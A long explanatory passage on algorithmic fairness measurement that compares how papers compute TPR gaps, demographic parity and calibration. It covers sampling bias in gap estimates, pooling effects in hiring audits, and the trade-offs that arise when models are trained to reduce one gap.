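Researchers disagree about what to call the property the RMS gap measures. De-Arteaga and colleagues relate their TPR gaps to equal opportunity, while Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2022), in *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*, say the same gaps come from equalised odds. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022), in *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, write that equal opportunity becomes equivalent to equalised odds once it applies to every class. That is true if the whole distribution of predictions must match across groups within each class, but it isn't true of the RMS gap they report, as the nurses show.

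### One name, several formulas

Two papers that both report an "RMS TPR gap" may not have computed the same quantity. Romanov and colleagues subtract one group's TPR from the other's. Han, Baldwin and Cohn measure how far each group's TPR is from the class's overall TPR and add up these distances over the groups, then take the root mean square over classes as before.

With two groups, the distances from the overall TPR always add up to the difference between the groups' TPRs, because the overall TPR lies between them. With more groups, the sum can be larger than the largest difference between any two groups. Suppose four groups of equal size have TPRs of 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7. The largest difference is 0.2, but each group is 0.1 from the overall rate of 0.8, so the distances add up to 0.4. With eight equal-sized groups, four at each TPR, they would add up to 0.8. Han, Baldwin and Cohn define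 fairness as one minus the gap, so summing the distances would give a score of −1 for four equal-sized groups with TPRs of 1, 1, 0 and 0.

Their published results show how misleading a direct comparison could be. They divide the people in the biographies into four groups by sex and economic status, and their ordinary classifier has an RMS gap of about 0.44. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi compare only men and women, and their ordinary classifier has an RMS gap of 0.17. Both classifiers use text representations from BERT, a pretrained language model, and both are about 81% accurate. A reader who saw only the two RMS gaps might conclude that the first classifier was much less fair than the second. Summing is only part of the reason for the difference, since the four-group figure also reflects gaps by economic status and comes from smaller groups.

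Demographic parity has the same problem when there are many classes. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi add up the gaps between men's and women's selection rates for each class. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, average them instead. Model 1 has a selection-rate gap of 0.18, so its rejection-rate gap must also be 0.18, and its demographic parity gap would be 0.36 by the sum and 0.18 by the average.

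With 28 classes, the sum is 28 times the average. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi report a demographic parity gap of 1.68 for their ordinary BERT classifier on the biographies. A difference between two rates can't exceed 1, but their sum can be as high as 2. As an average, the same result would be 0.06. In another experiment on the same biographies, three models that predict almost every occupation correctly have gaps between 0.42 and 0.46, so the true labels must differ between men and women by about that much. Errors by a classifier that is 81% accurate could add at most about 0.8, which would leave the total well short of 1.68, so the two experiments probably didn't calculate the gap in the same way.

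Developers can also summarise one rate over many groups in several ways. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) collects the summaries used in research papers and software. The table applies some of them, and Han, Baldwin and Cohn's sum, to the four TPRs of 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7.

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest TPR minus lowest | 0.20 |
| Largest distance from the average | 0.10 |
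| Mean distance from the average | 0.10 |
| Sum of distances from the average | 0.40 |
| Variance | 0.013 |
| Generalised entropy index, an inequality measure from economics (with its parameter α set to 2) | 0.008 |

This model would therefore pass or fail a target such as "a TPR gap below 0.15" depending on the formula. The names of the rates can mislead as well. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) uses "equal opportunity" for equal FPRs, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues call predictive equality. Anyone who sets or reports a target needs to give the formula along with the name.

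### Gaps that come from chance

The difference between two estimated TPRs can be positive or negative by chance. Over many classes, these errors tend to cancel in a signed average but not in the RMS gap, because squaring makes them all positive. The RMS gap is therefore too high on average, and it is above zero even when there is no real gap.

Suppose each class in a test set has 50 men and 50 women, and the true TPR is always 0.8 for both groups. Each group's estimated TPR has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032. The gap is the difference between two such estimates, so its variance is 0.0064. Because the true gap is zero, the average squared gap is also about 0.0064, and a perfectly even classifier would have an RMS gap of about √0.0064 = 0.08. With 28 classes, the largest gap would typically be about 0.18.

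Adding more classes of the same size doesn't help, because it only makes the result more reliably close to 0.08. The developer needs more people in each class, and four times as many to halve the error:

| Men and women in each class | RMS gap with no real difference |
|---|---|
| 50 of each | 0.08 |
| 200 of each | 0.04 |
| 800 of each | 0.02 |
| 5,000 of each | 0.008 |

Rare classes distort the RMS gap most because they have few test examples. De-Arteaga and colleagues set aside a quarter of the biographies for testing, so their test set has only about 350 rappers, men and women combined.

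Lum and colleagues show that all the summaries they collected share this upward bias. They simulated 5,000 people, divided them equally into between 5 and 150 groups, and found that the bias grew as the groups became smaller. This can distort comparisons between protected attributes. If a developer divides the same people into 15 age groups and 40 language groups, the model will seem to treat language groups less evenly than age groups, even if the real differences are the same size.

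Lum and colleagues show that the bias for the variance is exactly the average of the groups' squared standard errors. They propose subtracting an estimate of this bias and replacing any negative result with zero. William Cochran introduced the same correction in another context in 1954, and researchers who combine the results of many studies have long used it.

The correction carries over to the RMS gap by simple algebra. For two groups, the squared gap is exactly twice the variance, so the corrected squared gap is:

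corrected gap² = gap² − (men's standard error² + women's standard error²)

The developer averages these corrected squares over all the classes and takes the square root. In the example, the average squared gap of 0.0064 minus the correction of 0.0064 is zero, as it should be. Any one test set will give a result somewhat above or below zero.

Developers often bootstrap an interval, as Weerts did for the COMPAS gap. Bootstrapping doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse, because each resample contains the random error of the original sample and adds more. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people with identical true performance and calculated 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups, 1,000 times over. The intervals never included the true value of zero, and neither did those for the corrected variance. Intervals for a "double-corrected" variance, which also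 subtracts the error that resampling adds, included it 99.7% of the time. When the groups' true performance did differ, the double-corrected intervals included the true variance 94.9% of the time, compared with 15.4% for the uncorrected ones.

Weerts's interval may well be too high, because it came from ordinary bootstrapping of the difference between the highest and lowest group rates, and the group with the highest rate had only 11 records.

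Lum and colleagues also tested the correction on the US census data that Romanov and colleagues used, with a new classifier that was 87.3% accurate. White people made up 86% of the test set, while people in the smallest racial group made up 0.9% and people aged over 85 only 0.1%. The uncorrected intervals indicated a clear difference in TPR between racial groups and between age groups, but the double-corrected intervals included zero for both. A developer who retrained the model to remove the apparent disparity might therefore have given up accuracy to fix something that was mostly noise. The model may still treat the groups unequally, since the corrected intervals also include some real differences.

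The maximum gap is hard to estimate when there are many groups, because the developer has to measure every group well enough to rule it out as the worst. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the data needed to reliably test for a maximum gap of a given size grows in proportion to the number of groups. That number increases quickly when groups combine several attributes. For example, ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 groups.

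They propose a less strict measure based on conditional value-at-risk, which averages the gaps of the worst-off share of groups instead of taking the single worst. For the 28 invented occupations, where the only gap is 0.28, the average of the four largest gaps would be 0.07, between the mean of 0.01 and the maximum of 0.28. The amount of data needed with this measure grows at most with the square root of the number of groups, which is 32 for 1,024 groups. However, the measure can be much smaller than the maximum gap, so a low value doesn't rule out severe treatment of one small group.

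### Pooling can hide the gaps

All these summaries combine separately calculated gaps. Analysts sometimes combine the data first and calculate one gap from the total, which lets opposite differences cancel. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found a large example in records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants using their performance in online games. The data cover 3,372,132 applicants to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each position, a model scores the applicants and recommends those who score above 0.5. Employers are unlikely to consider the others.

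Over the whole dataset, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 0.90 of the highest. The study uses a US rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 can prompt scrutiny, so the pooled figures raise no concern by that standard. Researchers at pymetrics had reached the same conclusion in an earlier analysis.

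Bommasani and colleagues then calculated the ratio separately for each position with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race. They counted a position as having an adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. By this test, 10.62% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.32% on Asian applicants. If the models for these positions had recommended every group at the highest group's rate, they would have recommended 11,513 more applications from Black people and 29,320 more from Asian people.

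If an algorithm recommended only men for jobs as doctors and only women for jobs as nurses, the overall rates for men and women could match perfectly. Pooling would then hide the disparity, the reverse of the Berkeley admissions case, where pooling created the gap. Grouping similar jobs hid disparities almost as much as pooling all jobs. In computing and mathematical jobs, for example, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, but 16.7% of the individual positions had an adverse impact on them.

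When hundreds of positions are tested separately, some will fail by chance even if every model is even-handed. Bommasani and colleagues therefore adjust their significance tests for the number of positions. Without the adjustment, 17.6% of positions would count as having an adverse impact on Black applicants. However, most applicants didn't report a race, and the researchers expect that this makes them underestimate the total. They also don't know who would have done the job well, so their results concern only selection rates.

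They recommend that auditors measure adverse impact for each position, and warn that the official guidance for New York City's law on hiring algorithms appears to merge data from different positions and even different employers. An auditor who follows their advice ends up with hundreds of ratios and again has to decide how to summarise them. The 10.62% of positions with an adverse impact on Black applicants received 25.87% of all applications from Black people, so the problem looks more than twice as large when the auditor counts applications instead of positions.

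## How far a zero on one measure allows a gap on another

Model 1 has no gap in TPR or FPR, yet its selection rates differ by 0.18 between groups. The base rates and the model's TPR and FPR determine this difference exactly. Similar arithmetic gives a minimum for the TPR and FPR gaps of a model with equal selection rates.

### From equalised odds to selection rates

A group's selection rate is base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR. Collecting the terms that contain the base rate gives a more convenient form:

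selection rate = FPR + base rate × (TPR − FPR)

Under equalised odds, both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR. Subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's cancels the first term and leaves:

selection gap = (TPR − FPR) × difference in base rates

For Model 1 this is (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.18.

TPR − FPR measures how well the decisions separate qualified from unqualified people. It is 1 for the perfect predictor and 0 for the coin flip. So if a model satisfies equalised odds and the base rates differ, making it better at separating them widens the selection gap. If the developer improved the score until the TPR was 0.9 and the FPR 0.1 in both groups, the gap would grow from 0.18 to 0.24, and the ratio of the selection rates would fall from 0.64 to 0.52. The same thing happens in trained systems. One of Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi's classifiers gets almost every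 occupation in the biographies right, and it has an RMS gap of 0.001 but a demographic parity gap, summed over occupations, of 0.46.

### From equal selection rates to error rates

Now suppose the selection rates are equal and the base rates are not. Write p for a group's base rate, T for its TPR, F for its FPR and s for its selection rate. Subtract B's selection rate from A's, then add and subtract the rate that A would have if the model applied B's T and F to it:

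s_A − s_B = p_A (T_A − T_B) + (1 − p_A)(F_A − F_B) + (p_A − p_B)(T_B − F_B)

The left side is zero, so the last term must cancel the first two. Those two terms are a weighted average of the differences in TPR and FPR, with weights p_A and 1 − p_A, and an average can't be larger in size than the larger of the things it averages. Therefore, for any model that selects qualified people more often than unqualified ones:

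larger of the TPR gap and the FPR gap ≥ difference in base rates × (T_B − F_B)

Swapping the groups gives a second bound that uses A's rates, and both must hold.

Model 2 uses the same score as Model 1 but has a stricter threshold for group A and a looser one for group B, so that it selects 400 people from each. The table also gives the impact ratio (the lower selection rate divided by the higher one) and the precision (the share of selected people who are qualified).

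| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from A (qualified + unqualified) | 500 (400 + 100) | 400 (360 + 40) |
| Selected from B (qualified + unqualified) | 320 (160 + 160) | 400 (170 + 230) |
| Selection rate in A and B | 0.50 and 0.32 | 0.40 and 0.40 |
| Selection gap | 0.18 | 0 |
| Impact ratio | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| TPR in A and B | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.72 and 0.85 |
| TPR gap | 0 | 0.13 |
| FPR in A and B | 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.08 and 0.2875 |
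| FPR gap | 0 | 0.2075 |
| RMS gap over the two classes | 0 | 0.173 |
| Precision in A and B | 0.80 and 0.50 | 0.90 and 0.425 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 78% |

With B's rates, the bound for Model 2 is 0.3 × (0.85 − 0.2875) = 0.169. With A's rates, it is 0.3 × (0.72 − 0.08) = 0.192. The larger actual gap, 0.2075, exceeds both bounds.

The two models are almost equally accurate overall, so accuracy is little help in choosing between them, but they select quite different people. Compared with Model 1, Model 2 accepts 40 fewer qualified and 60 fewer unqualified people from group A, and 10 more qualified and 70 more unqualified people from group B. Model 1 is 80% accurate in both groups, whereas Model 2 is 82% accurate in A and 74% in B. A deployer could also get an intermediate result by using Model 1 for some applicants and Model 2 for the rest.

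Equalised odds determines the selection gap exactly, but equal selection rates set only a minimum for the error-rate gaps, which can be much larger. The lazy selector also has equal selection rates. The minimum calculated from group A's rates is 0.18, but the selector's actual error-rate gaps are 0.30.

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove a version that also covers models with a gap on both measures. The selection gap plus the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps must be at least the difference in base rates times TPR − FPR, using either group's rates. Model 1 meets this bound exactly, with a selection gap of 0.18 and no gap in TPR or FPR. If a firm wants all three gaps below 0.05, the sum must be below 0.10, so with these base rates TPR − FPR must be below 0.10 / 0.30, or one third, in each group, compared with 0.6 for Model 1.

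An operator can stay exactly on the bound by taking a model that satisfies equalised odds and replacing its decision with a fixed one for a random share of people. For example, the operator could accept a random half of all applicants and use Model 1 for the others. The TPR would be 0.9 and the FPR 0.6 in both groups, and the selection rates would be 0.75 and 0.66. That halves the selection gap to 0.09 and raises the impact ratio to 0.88, but the operator would accept 780 unqualified people instead of 260. Rejecting a random half instead would also halve the gap, but the selection rates would be 0.25 and 0.16 and the ratio would still be 0.64, so it is an improvement only if the target is the difference.

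### When both gaps can be zero

The product (TPR − FPR) × difference in base rates is zero only if one factor is zero. So a model can satisfy both demographic parity and equalised odds only if the base rates are equal or the model selects unqualified and qualified people at the same rate.

Bargh and colleagues, who work at the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, prove this and show how it looks on the ROC plot. For a given selection rate, the possible combinations of FPR and TPR in a group lie on a straight line, whose slope depends on the base rate. For a selection rate of 0.40, the lines are:

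- group A: TPR = 0.8 − FPR
- group B: TPR = 2 − 4 × FPR

The two lines cross on the diagonal, where the TPR and FPR are both 0.4. Model 2's two operating points are where the lines meet the score's ROC curve. The lines spread apart above the diagonal, so the more informative the score, the further apart the two groups' operating points have to be. B's point has the higher TPR and the higher FPR because fewer of its members are qualified, so the model has to select from further down the ranking to fill the same number of places.

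Demographic parity conflicts with equalised odds as a whole, but it can hold alongside either equal TPRs or equal FPRs. In one of Bargh and colleagues' scenarios for their hypothetical bank, the classifier selects 30% of both the established and the younger applicants and has a TPR of 0.7 for both. The difference in base rates then appears only in the FPR, which is 0.10 for the established applicants and 0.26 for the younger ones. In another scenario, the selection rate is 35% and the FPR 0.3 for both groups, but the TPR is 0.45 for established applicants and 0.80 for younger ones. A model can therefore satisfy both parity and equal opportunity when base rates differ, though it would have to distinguish positives from negatives less well in one group than in the other.

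Bargh and colleagues recommend that auditors who lack true labels, and so check only selection rates, examine the base rates before relying on a parity result. This check should cover the training and test data and the people the operator later applies the model to. They assume the labels are trustworthy, which they consider realistic for loan repayment but often not for past hiring decisions. If the labels are wrong, the base rates in the formulas are wrong too.

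Equal base rates remove the conflict between demographic parity and equalised odds, but a model can still satisfy the first and violate the second. If half of each group were qualified, a model with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in group A, and 0.5 for both in group B, would select half of each group but have a gap of 0.3 in both TPR and FPR.

Many group-fairness measures compare groups by the average of some function of people's data, such as whether the model selects them. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if the groups' data differ in any way, no finite list of such measures can rule out a gap on another one, even when the base rates are equal. Their proof represents the difference between the groups as a vector and each measure as a direction. There is no gap on a measure when its direction is perpendicular to the vector. Since the vector is not perpendicular to itself, there is always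 a gap on the measure that points in the same direction. This is a strong argument against treating a completed checklist as proof of fairness. It is less useful for deciding which gaps to worry about because, as Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge, the measure that fails may have nothing to do with the decision at hand.

### Precision and calibration

Demographic parity is calculated over everybody, and equalised odds over people with the same true label. A third family of measures is calculated over people who received the same decision or score, and compares the share in each group who turned out to be qualified. Predictive parity requires equal precision across groups. Calibration applies the same idea to scores, so people who score 0.7, for example, are equally likely to be qualified whichever group they belong to.

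Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that if a score means different things in two groups, its user has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently. Model 1 creates this incentive because four in five of the people it selects from A are qualified, but only half of those it selects from B. An employer who knew this might start to discount its recommendations for B. The difference in the share who are qualified is larger under Model 2, which equalises selection rates.

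This family was at the centre of the argument over COMPAS. In 2016 ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to get a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows that they could both be right, and that predictive parity and equal error rates could not both hold because the two groups reoffended at different rates.

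The argument needs one identity. Among the people a model selects, the ratio of unqualified to qualified is (1 − precision) / precision. The same ratio is also (1 − base rate) × FPR divided by base rate × TPR. Setting the two equal and solving for the FPR gives:

FPR = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × TPR

If two groups have the same precision and TPR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ. For both groups of applicants to have a precision of 0.8 and a TPR of 0.8, the FPR would have to be 0.20 in group A and 0.05 in group B.

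Chouldechova's COMPAS data cover 6,150 defendants, and the positive label means that the person reoffended within two years. The base rate is 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. The first factor in the identity, the odds of reoffending, is about 1.04 for black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants, so with equal precision and equal TPRs the FPR would be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. COMPAS also has a higher TPR for black defendants, which widens the difference. Chouldechova also finds large error-rate gaps at the stricter cut-off for "high risk" that some critics of ProPublica preferred.

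A gap in false positive rate (FPR) can lead to unequal punishment. In Chouldechova's simplest sentencing model, a high-risk label brings the maximum penalty and a low-risk label the minimum. Among defendants who don't reoffend, the average difference in penalty between black and white defendants is the FPR gap times the difference between the two penalties. If a high-risk label added 12 months, an FPR gap of 0.2 would mean that non-reoffenders in the group with the higher FPR served an average of 2.4 months more than those in the other group.

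*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) describes two exceptions to Chouldechova's result: equal base rates, and a model with no false positives. In the second case, precision is 1 and the FPR is 0 in both groups, and the model can still miss qualified people as long as it misses the same share of them in each group.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result for scores. They consider three conditions. The first is calibration within each group, meaning that a fraction v of the people with score v are qualified. The other two are that qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and that unqualified people do too. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

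The proof can be followed with groups A and B, whose base rates are 0.5 and 0.2. Suppose unqualified people have the same average score x in both groups, and qualified people have the same average score y. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 for A and 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2 for B. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every unqualified person scores 0 and every qualified person scores 1. The argument doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so it applies to human judges who estimate risks as well as to software.

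Calibration also conflicts with demographic parity if parity means equal average scores, because calibrated averages equal the base rates. But yes-or-no decisions can satisfy both predictive parity and demographic parity. *Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) shows that when both hold, the ratio of the groups' TPRs is the inverse of the ratio of their base rates. Suppose a model selects 200 of the 1,000 people in each group, and 160 of each 200 are qualified. Selection rates and precision are equal, but the TPR is 160 / 500 = 0.32 in A and 160 / 200 = 0.80 in B. Among the rejected, 340 of 800 people in A are qualified, compared with 40 of 800 in B. Predictive parity doesn't reflect this difference because it is calculated only from the people the model selects.

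Like demographic parity, predictive parity can be manipulated. Favier and Calders describe a university whose admissions model has lower precision for men than for women. In their view, the fair remedy is to lower the threshold for women and admit more borderline candidates, many of whom would do well. The university instead proposes admitting a few women who will clearly drop out, which also equalises precision and takes the staff less work.

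### Approximate versions

These proofs all concern exact equality, but few organisations need gaps of exactly zero. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version of their theorem, in which a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. For demographic parity and equalised odds, the bound from Matsui Smola and Smola sets a minimum for the sum of the gaps. If TPR − FPR is 0.6 and the base rates differ by 0.3, the gaps must add up to at least 0.18. If the base rates differ by only 0.05, a total of 0.03 may be enough, which few audits could distinguish from chance.

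Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, study the same question for FPR, precision and the false negative rate, which is one minus the TPR. They divide each rate into steps of 0.01 and count the combinations that keep all three gaps within a tolerance, over a wide range of base rates. The count rises from 3,640 at a tolerance of zero to 199,314 at 0.1. At 0.05, many combinations qualify as long as the base rates differ by less than 0.2. The counts depend on the step size, so they are useful only for comparison with each other.

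Groups A and B are outside that range, but all three gaps could still stay within 0.05. If the TPR in A is 0.8, Chouldechova's identity implies that this would require a precision of about 0.9 or higher in A and an FPR below 0.04 in B, compared with 0.20 for Model 1. The developer would need a much better score, not just different thresholds.

Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets, with precision capped at 70%, for sets of people of a given size that would meet the constraints on all three measures. For employment in New York, where the base rates are 44% for women and 49% for men, they found one at every size they tried. For diabetes risk in Bangladesh, where the base rates are 90% for women and 45% for men, they found one only if the model selected 5% to 10% of people.

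A small difference in base rates doesn't guarantee a solution. In results from a Ukrainian-language school test, the base rates are 4.3% for female students and 10.7% for male students, a difference of 6.4 points, but no set worked. The first factor in Chouldechova's identity is 2.7 times as large for male students as for female students, while the ratio between groups in the employment data is 1.2. When outcomes are rare, the ratio of the base rates is a better warning sign than the difference.

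These searches used the true outcomes to pick people, whereas a developer has only their applications. Bell and colleagues note that if a suitable set of people exists, so does a model that selects it, but that model could be as trivial as a list of which rows to choose. A solution therefore shows that the base rates don't rule out a fair model, but it doesn't show whether anyone could train one.

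## Experiments that optimise one measure and report the others

There are mathematical limits on how small several gaps can be at once, but few trained models are close to them. When a developer trains a model to reduce one gap, the others may shrink, stay the same or grow. Researchers have tested this on tweets, biographies, photographs and court records. The outcome depends largely on which gaps the model starts with and how strongly the training targets the chosen gap.

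### How a measure enters training

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that rises as the predictions get worse. The most direct way to bring in fairness is to add a penalty:

objective = loss + λ × gap

The developer chooses λ. Setting it to zero gives ordinary training, and raising it allows a larger increase in loss in exchange for a smaller gap.

Suppose the loss is the error rate, which is 20% for Model 1 and 22% for Model 2, and the penalty is λ times the selection gap, which is 0.18 for Model 1 and zero for Model 2. With λ = 0.2, the objective is 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.236 for Model 1 and 0.22 for Model 2, so Model 2 is preferred, as it is for any λ above about 0.11. If the penalty is on the TPR gap instead, Model 1 is preferred for any λ because it has no TPR gap and a lower error rate.

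A rate that is missing from the formula can affect the result only through the loss. For example, an alternative to Model 2 might also select 400 people from each group, of whom 380 in A and 150 in B are qualified. Both models have equal selection rates and an accuracy of 78%, so they have the same objective value under a penalty on the selection gap. But the TPR gap is 0.13 for Model 2 and 0.01 for the alternative, while the FPR gap is 0.21 for Model 2 and 0.27 for the alternative. A developer who trains for equal selection rates could end up with either model, depending, for example, on the random starting point.

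Developers can also use a constraint, which limits the gap instead of penalising it. Software often handles a constraint by training many models with different trade-offs. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, used a Fairlearn tool of this kind, which reweights and relabels the training examples in a range of ways and produces a model for each. The developer then picks one.

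Reweighting can also be used on its own. The developer gives more influence to examples of rare combinations, such as female surgeons, and then trains as usual. Erasure aims to remove whatever reveals a person's group from the representation, the list of numbers into which a neural network converts an input before classifying it. Neither method needs a fairness measure in its objective, so neither directly optimises the gaps that the developer reports afterwards.

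### The penalty is usually a stand-in

A tiny change in the model's parameters usually moves nobody across the threshold, so the TPR doesn't change and training has no gradient to follow. Developers therefore penalise a smoother quantity that tends to move with the TPR.

In *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) penalise differences in average loss. Within each class, they take the absolute difference between each group's average loss and the average loss of the whole class. They sum these differences over all classes and groups and multiply by λ. If the model gives a qualified person a probability p of being qualified, the usual loss is −log p. The average loss over a group's qualified members is then roughly −log TPR, so equal losses should mean roughly equal TPRs.

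The approximation can fail badly. Suppose the model gives every qualified member of group A a probability of 0.6. In group B it gives half of the qualified members 0.9 and the other half 0.4. The average loss is 0.51 in both groups, so there is no penalty. With a threshold of 0.5, though, the TPR is 1 in group A and 0.5 in group B.

The logarithm also makes the penalty weight a gap much more heavily in classes that the model recognises poorly. TPRs of 0.9 and 0.8 differ by 0.1, as do TPRs of 0.2 and 0.1, but the second difference is nearly six times as large on the logarithmic scale.

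Other stand-ins have similar problems, as Han, Jiang and colleagues found with their penalty on average scores. A developer who monitors only the penalty during training may therefore report a success that doesn't show up in the actual measure.

### Training for equal TPRs in text

Shen and colleagues tested their penalty on two tasks and reported the RMS gap. In the first, a model classifies tweets as happy or sad, and the groups are tweets in African American English and in Standard American English. The 100,000 training tweets are deliberately skewed so that 80% of those in African American English are happy, compared with 20% of those in Standard American English. The test data are balanced, so a model that has learned to associate dialect with mood will make many errors. The second task uses the biographies and 28 occupations from De-Arteaga and colleagues' dataset, with men and women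 as the groups.

The table shows accuracy and the RMS gap, averaged over ten runs. Adversarial training adds networks trained to predict the group from the model's representation, and trains the model to make their predictions less accurate.

| Method | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: RMS gap | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: RMS gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.1% | 0.402 | 82.2% | 0.167 |
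| Adversarial training | 74.5% | 0.306 | 79.7% | 0.168 |
| Reweighting | 76.2% | 0.147 | 76.2% | 0.086 |
| Penalty on loss differences | 75.0% | 0.108 | 81.5% | 0.128 |

The penalty, which was designed to reduce the RMS gap, produced the smallest gap on the tweets and made the model more accurate on the balanced test data. On the biographies, reweighting reduced the gap more than the penalty did, but it lowered accuracy by six points, while the penalty lowered it by less than one.

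The large number of classes probably explains part of this. About one biography in 280 belongs to a rapper, so a training batch of 1,000 would contain three or four, and the difference between the men's and women's losses among them would be mostly noise. Shen and colleagues found that their penalty did worse on the biographies than a method that resamples the data, which they attribute to the imbalance between occupations. When they kept only the eight most common occupations, the comparison looked more like the one for tweets. Another method, which imposed equal opportunity as a constraint, didn't converge on the biographies.

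Shen and colleagues don't report demographic parity, but their results on the tweets limit how large the gap could be. Half of each group's test tweets are happy, so the selection gap is the average of the TPR and FPR differences and can't exceed the RMS gap. The penalised model's selection gap was therefore at most 0.108. The ordinary model's was between 0.28 and 0.40 if its TPR and FPR differences had the same sign, which the skewed training data make likely. In that case, training for equal TPRs also reduced the demographic parity gap.

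That calculation doesn't work for the biographies because men and women have different base rates in most occupations, so a classifier can have a tiny RMS gap and a large demographic parity gap.

### Erasing the group

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi erase group information using a measure from data compression, the number of bits needed to store a set of representations to a given precision. Similar representations need few bits. Their method makes groups hard to recognise by spreading out the representations within each group, which raises the number of bits per group. When the representations must also keep information for a task, the method squeezes all of them into a smaller space so that the groups overlap, and an ordinary loss term preserves the task information.

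Simai and colleagues train an encoder that turns a language model's representation into a shorter code, and a decoder that rebuilds the original from the code and the group label. Since the decoder receives the label separately, the code doesn't need to contain it. A penalty on the statistical dependence between code and group removes the group information from the code, and a weight λ sets the strength of the penalty.

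Complete erasure would guarantee demographic parity, because if the code has the same distribution in every group, so does any decision made from the code alone, whatever the threshold. It wouldn't guarantee equalised odds, which a useful model can't satisfy alongside demographic parity if base rates differ. In effect, erasure favours demographic parity over the other measures.

Simai and colleagues report both demographic parity and the RMS gap for happy and sad tweets, with dialect as the group. At a demographic parity gap of about 0.03, a classifier trained on their codes was about 69% accurate, while the best earlier method was about 60% accurate without sentiment labels and 67% with them. Their classifier was about 70% accurate at an RMS gap of about 0.04 and about 71% at 0.095. These figures come from two separate trade-off curves, so the model with the small parity gap may not be the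 one with the small RMS gap. They show that erasure can make either gap small on a two-class task, but not how the two gaps change together.

Their erasure was also incomplete. They tested 20 separate samples of test tweets for remaining dependence between the code and the dialect. With 1,000 tweets in each sample they never detected any, but with 5,000 they detected it in ten of the 20.

Another of their experiments shows how weak the connection between group information and gaps can be. It uses steering, which edits a representation so that it appears to belong to another group. The groups were toxic and non-toxic prompts, and a classifier had to identify each prompt's topic. An existing method, activation addition, made a toxicity classifier label 99.4% of the toxic prompts as non-toxic, but the RMS gap in recognising topics was 0.194, compared with 0.195 without editing. Simai and colleagues'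 own method had this effect on a smaller share, 92.9%, but reduced the gap to 0.080.

### Evidence that measures move together

*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against worrying about the choice of measure. Chen and colleagues applied eight methods for reducing bias, including reweighting, adversarial training and Hardt and colleagues' post-processing for equalised odds, to 32 tasks with a single protected attribute. The tasks use tabular data, with one row of recorded facts per person, to predict income, reoffending, credit, bank deposits and healthcare needs. Chen and colleagues ran each method 20 times on every task, using four types of model.

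Chen and colleagues measured the selection gap, the TPR gap and the average odds difference (the average of the TPR and FPR differences) before and after applying each method. Across 256 combinations of method and task, the changes in the three measures had statistically significant positive correlations with one another. They note that earlier studies had found the same. This suggests that a developer who used an off-the-shelf method to optimise any one of the three would usually have improved the other two.

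The correlation between the selection gap and the average odds difference is partly built into the definitions. If half of each group were qualified, the two would be equal. The average odds difference also includes the TPR difference, so those two are partly correlated by definition. But the definitions don't require the selection gap and the TPR gap to move together, so their correlation is an empirical finding.

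The direction of the gaps in the ordinary models explains much of this. On average, those models had a selection rate of 0.49 for the better-off group and 0.35 for the other group, with TPRs of 0.70 and 0.61 and FPRs of 0.33 and 0.23. All three rates were higher for the better-off group, so any method that shifted decisions towards the other group narrowed all three differences.

The example of the 2,000 applicants shows how this works and when it stops working. Suppose a developer uses Model 1's threshold for group A but starts with a stricter one for group B, which gives B a TPR of 0.72 and an FPR of 0.08. The developer then lowers B's threshold in two steps.

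| Threshold for B | Selected from B | Selection gap | TPR gap | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter than A's | 208 | 0.292 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Same as A's | 320 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Looser than A's | 500 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

In the first step, all three gaps shrink. In the second, the selection gap closes and the other two widen again. A study will therefore find that the measures agree if its models start in the first row and don't move far, but not if it drives one measure to zero.

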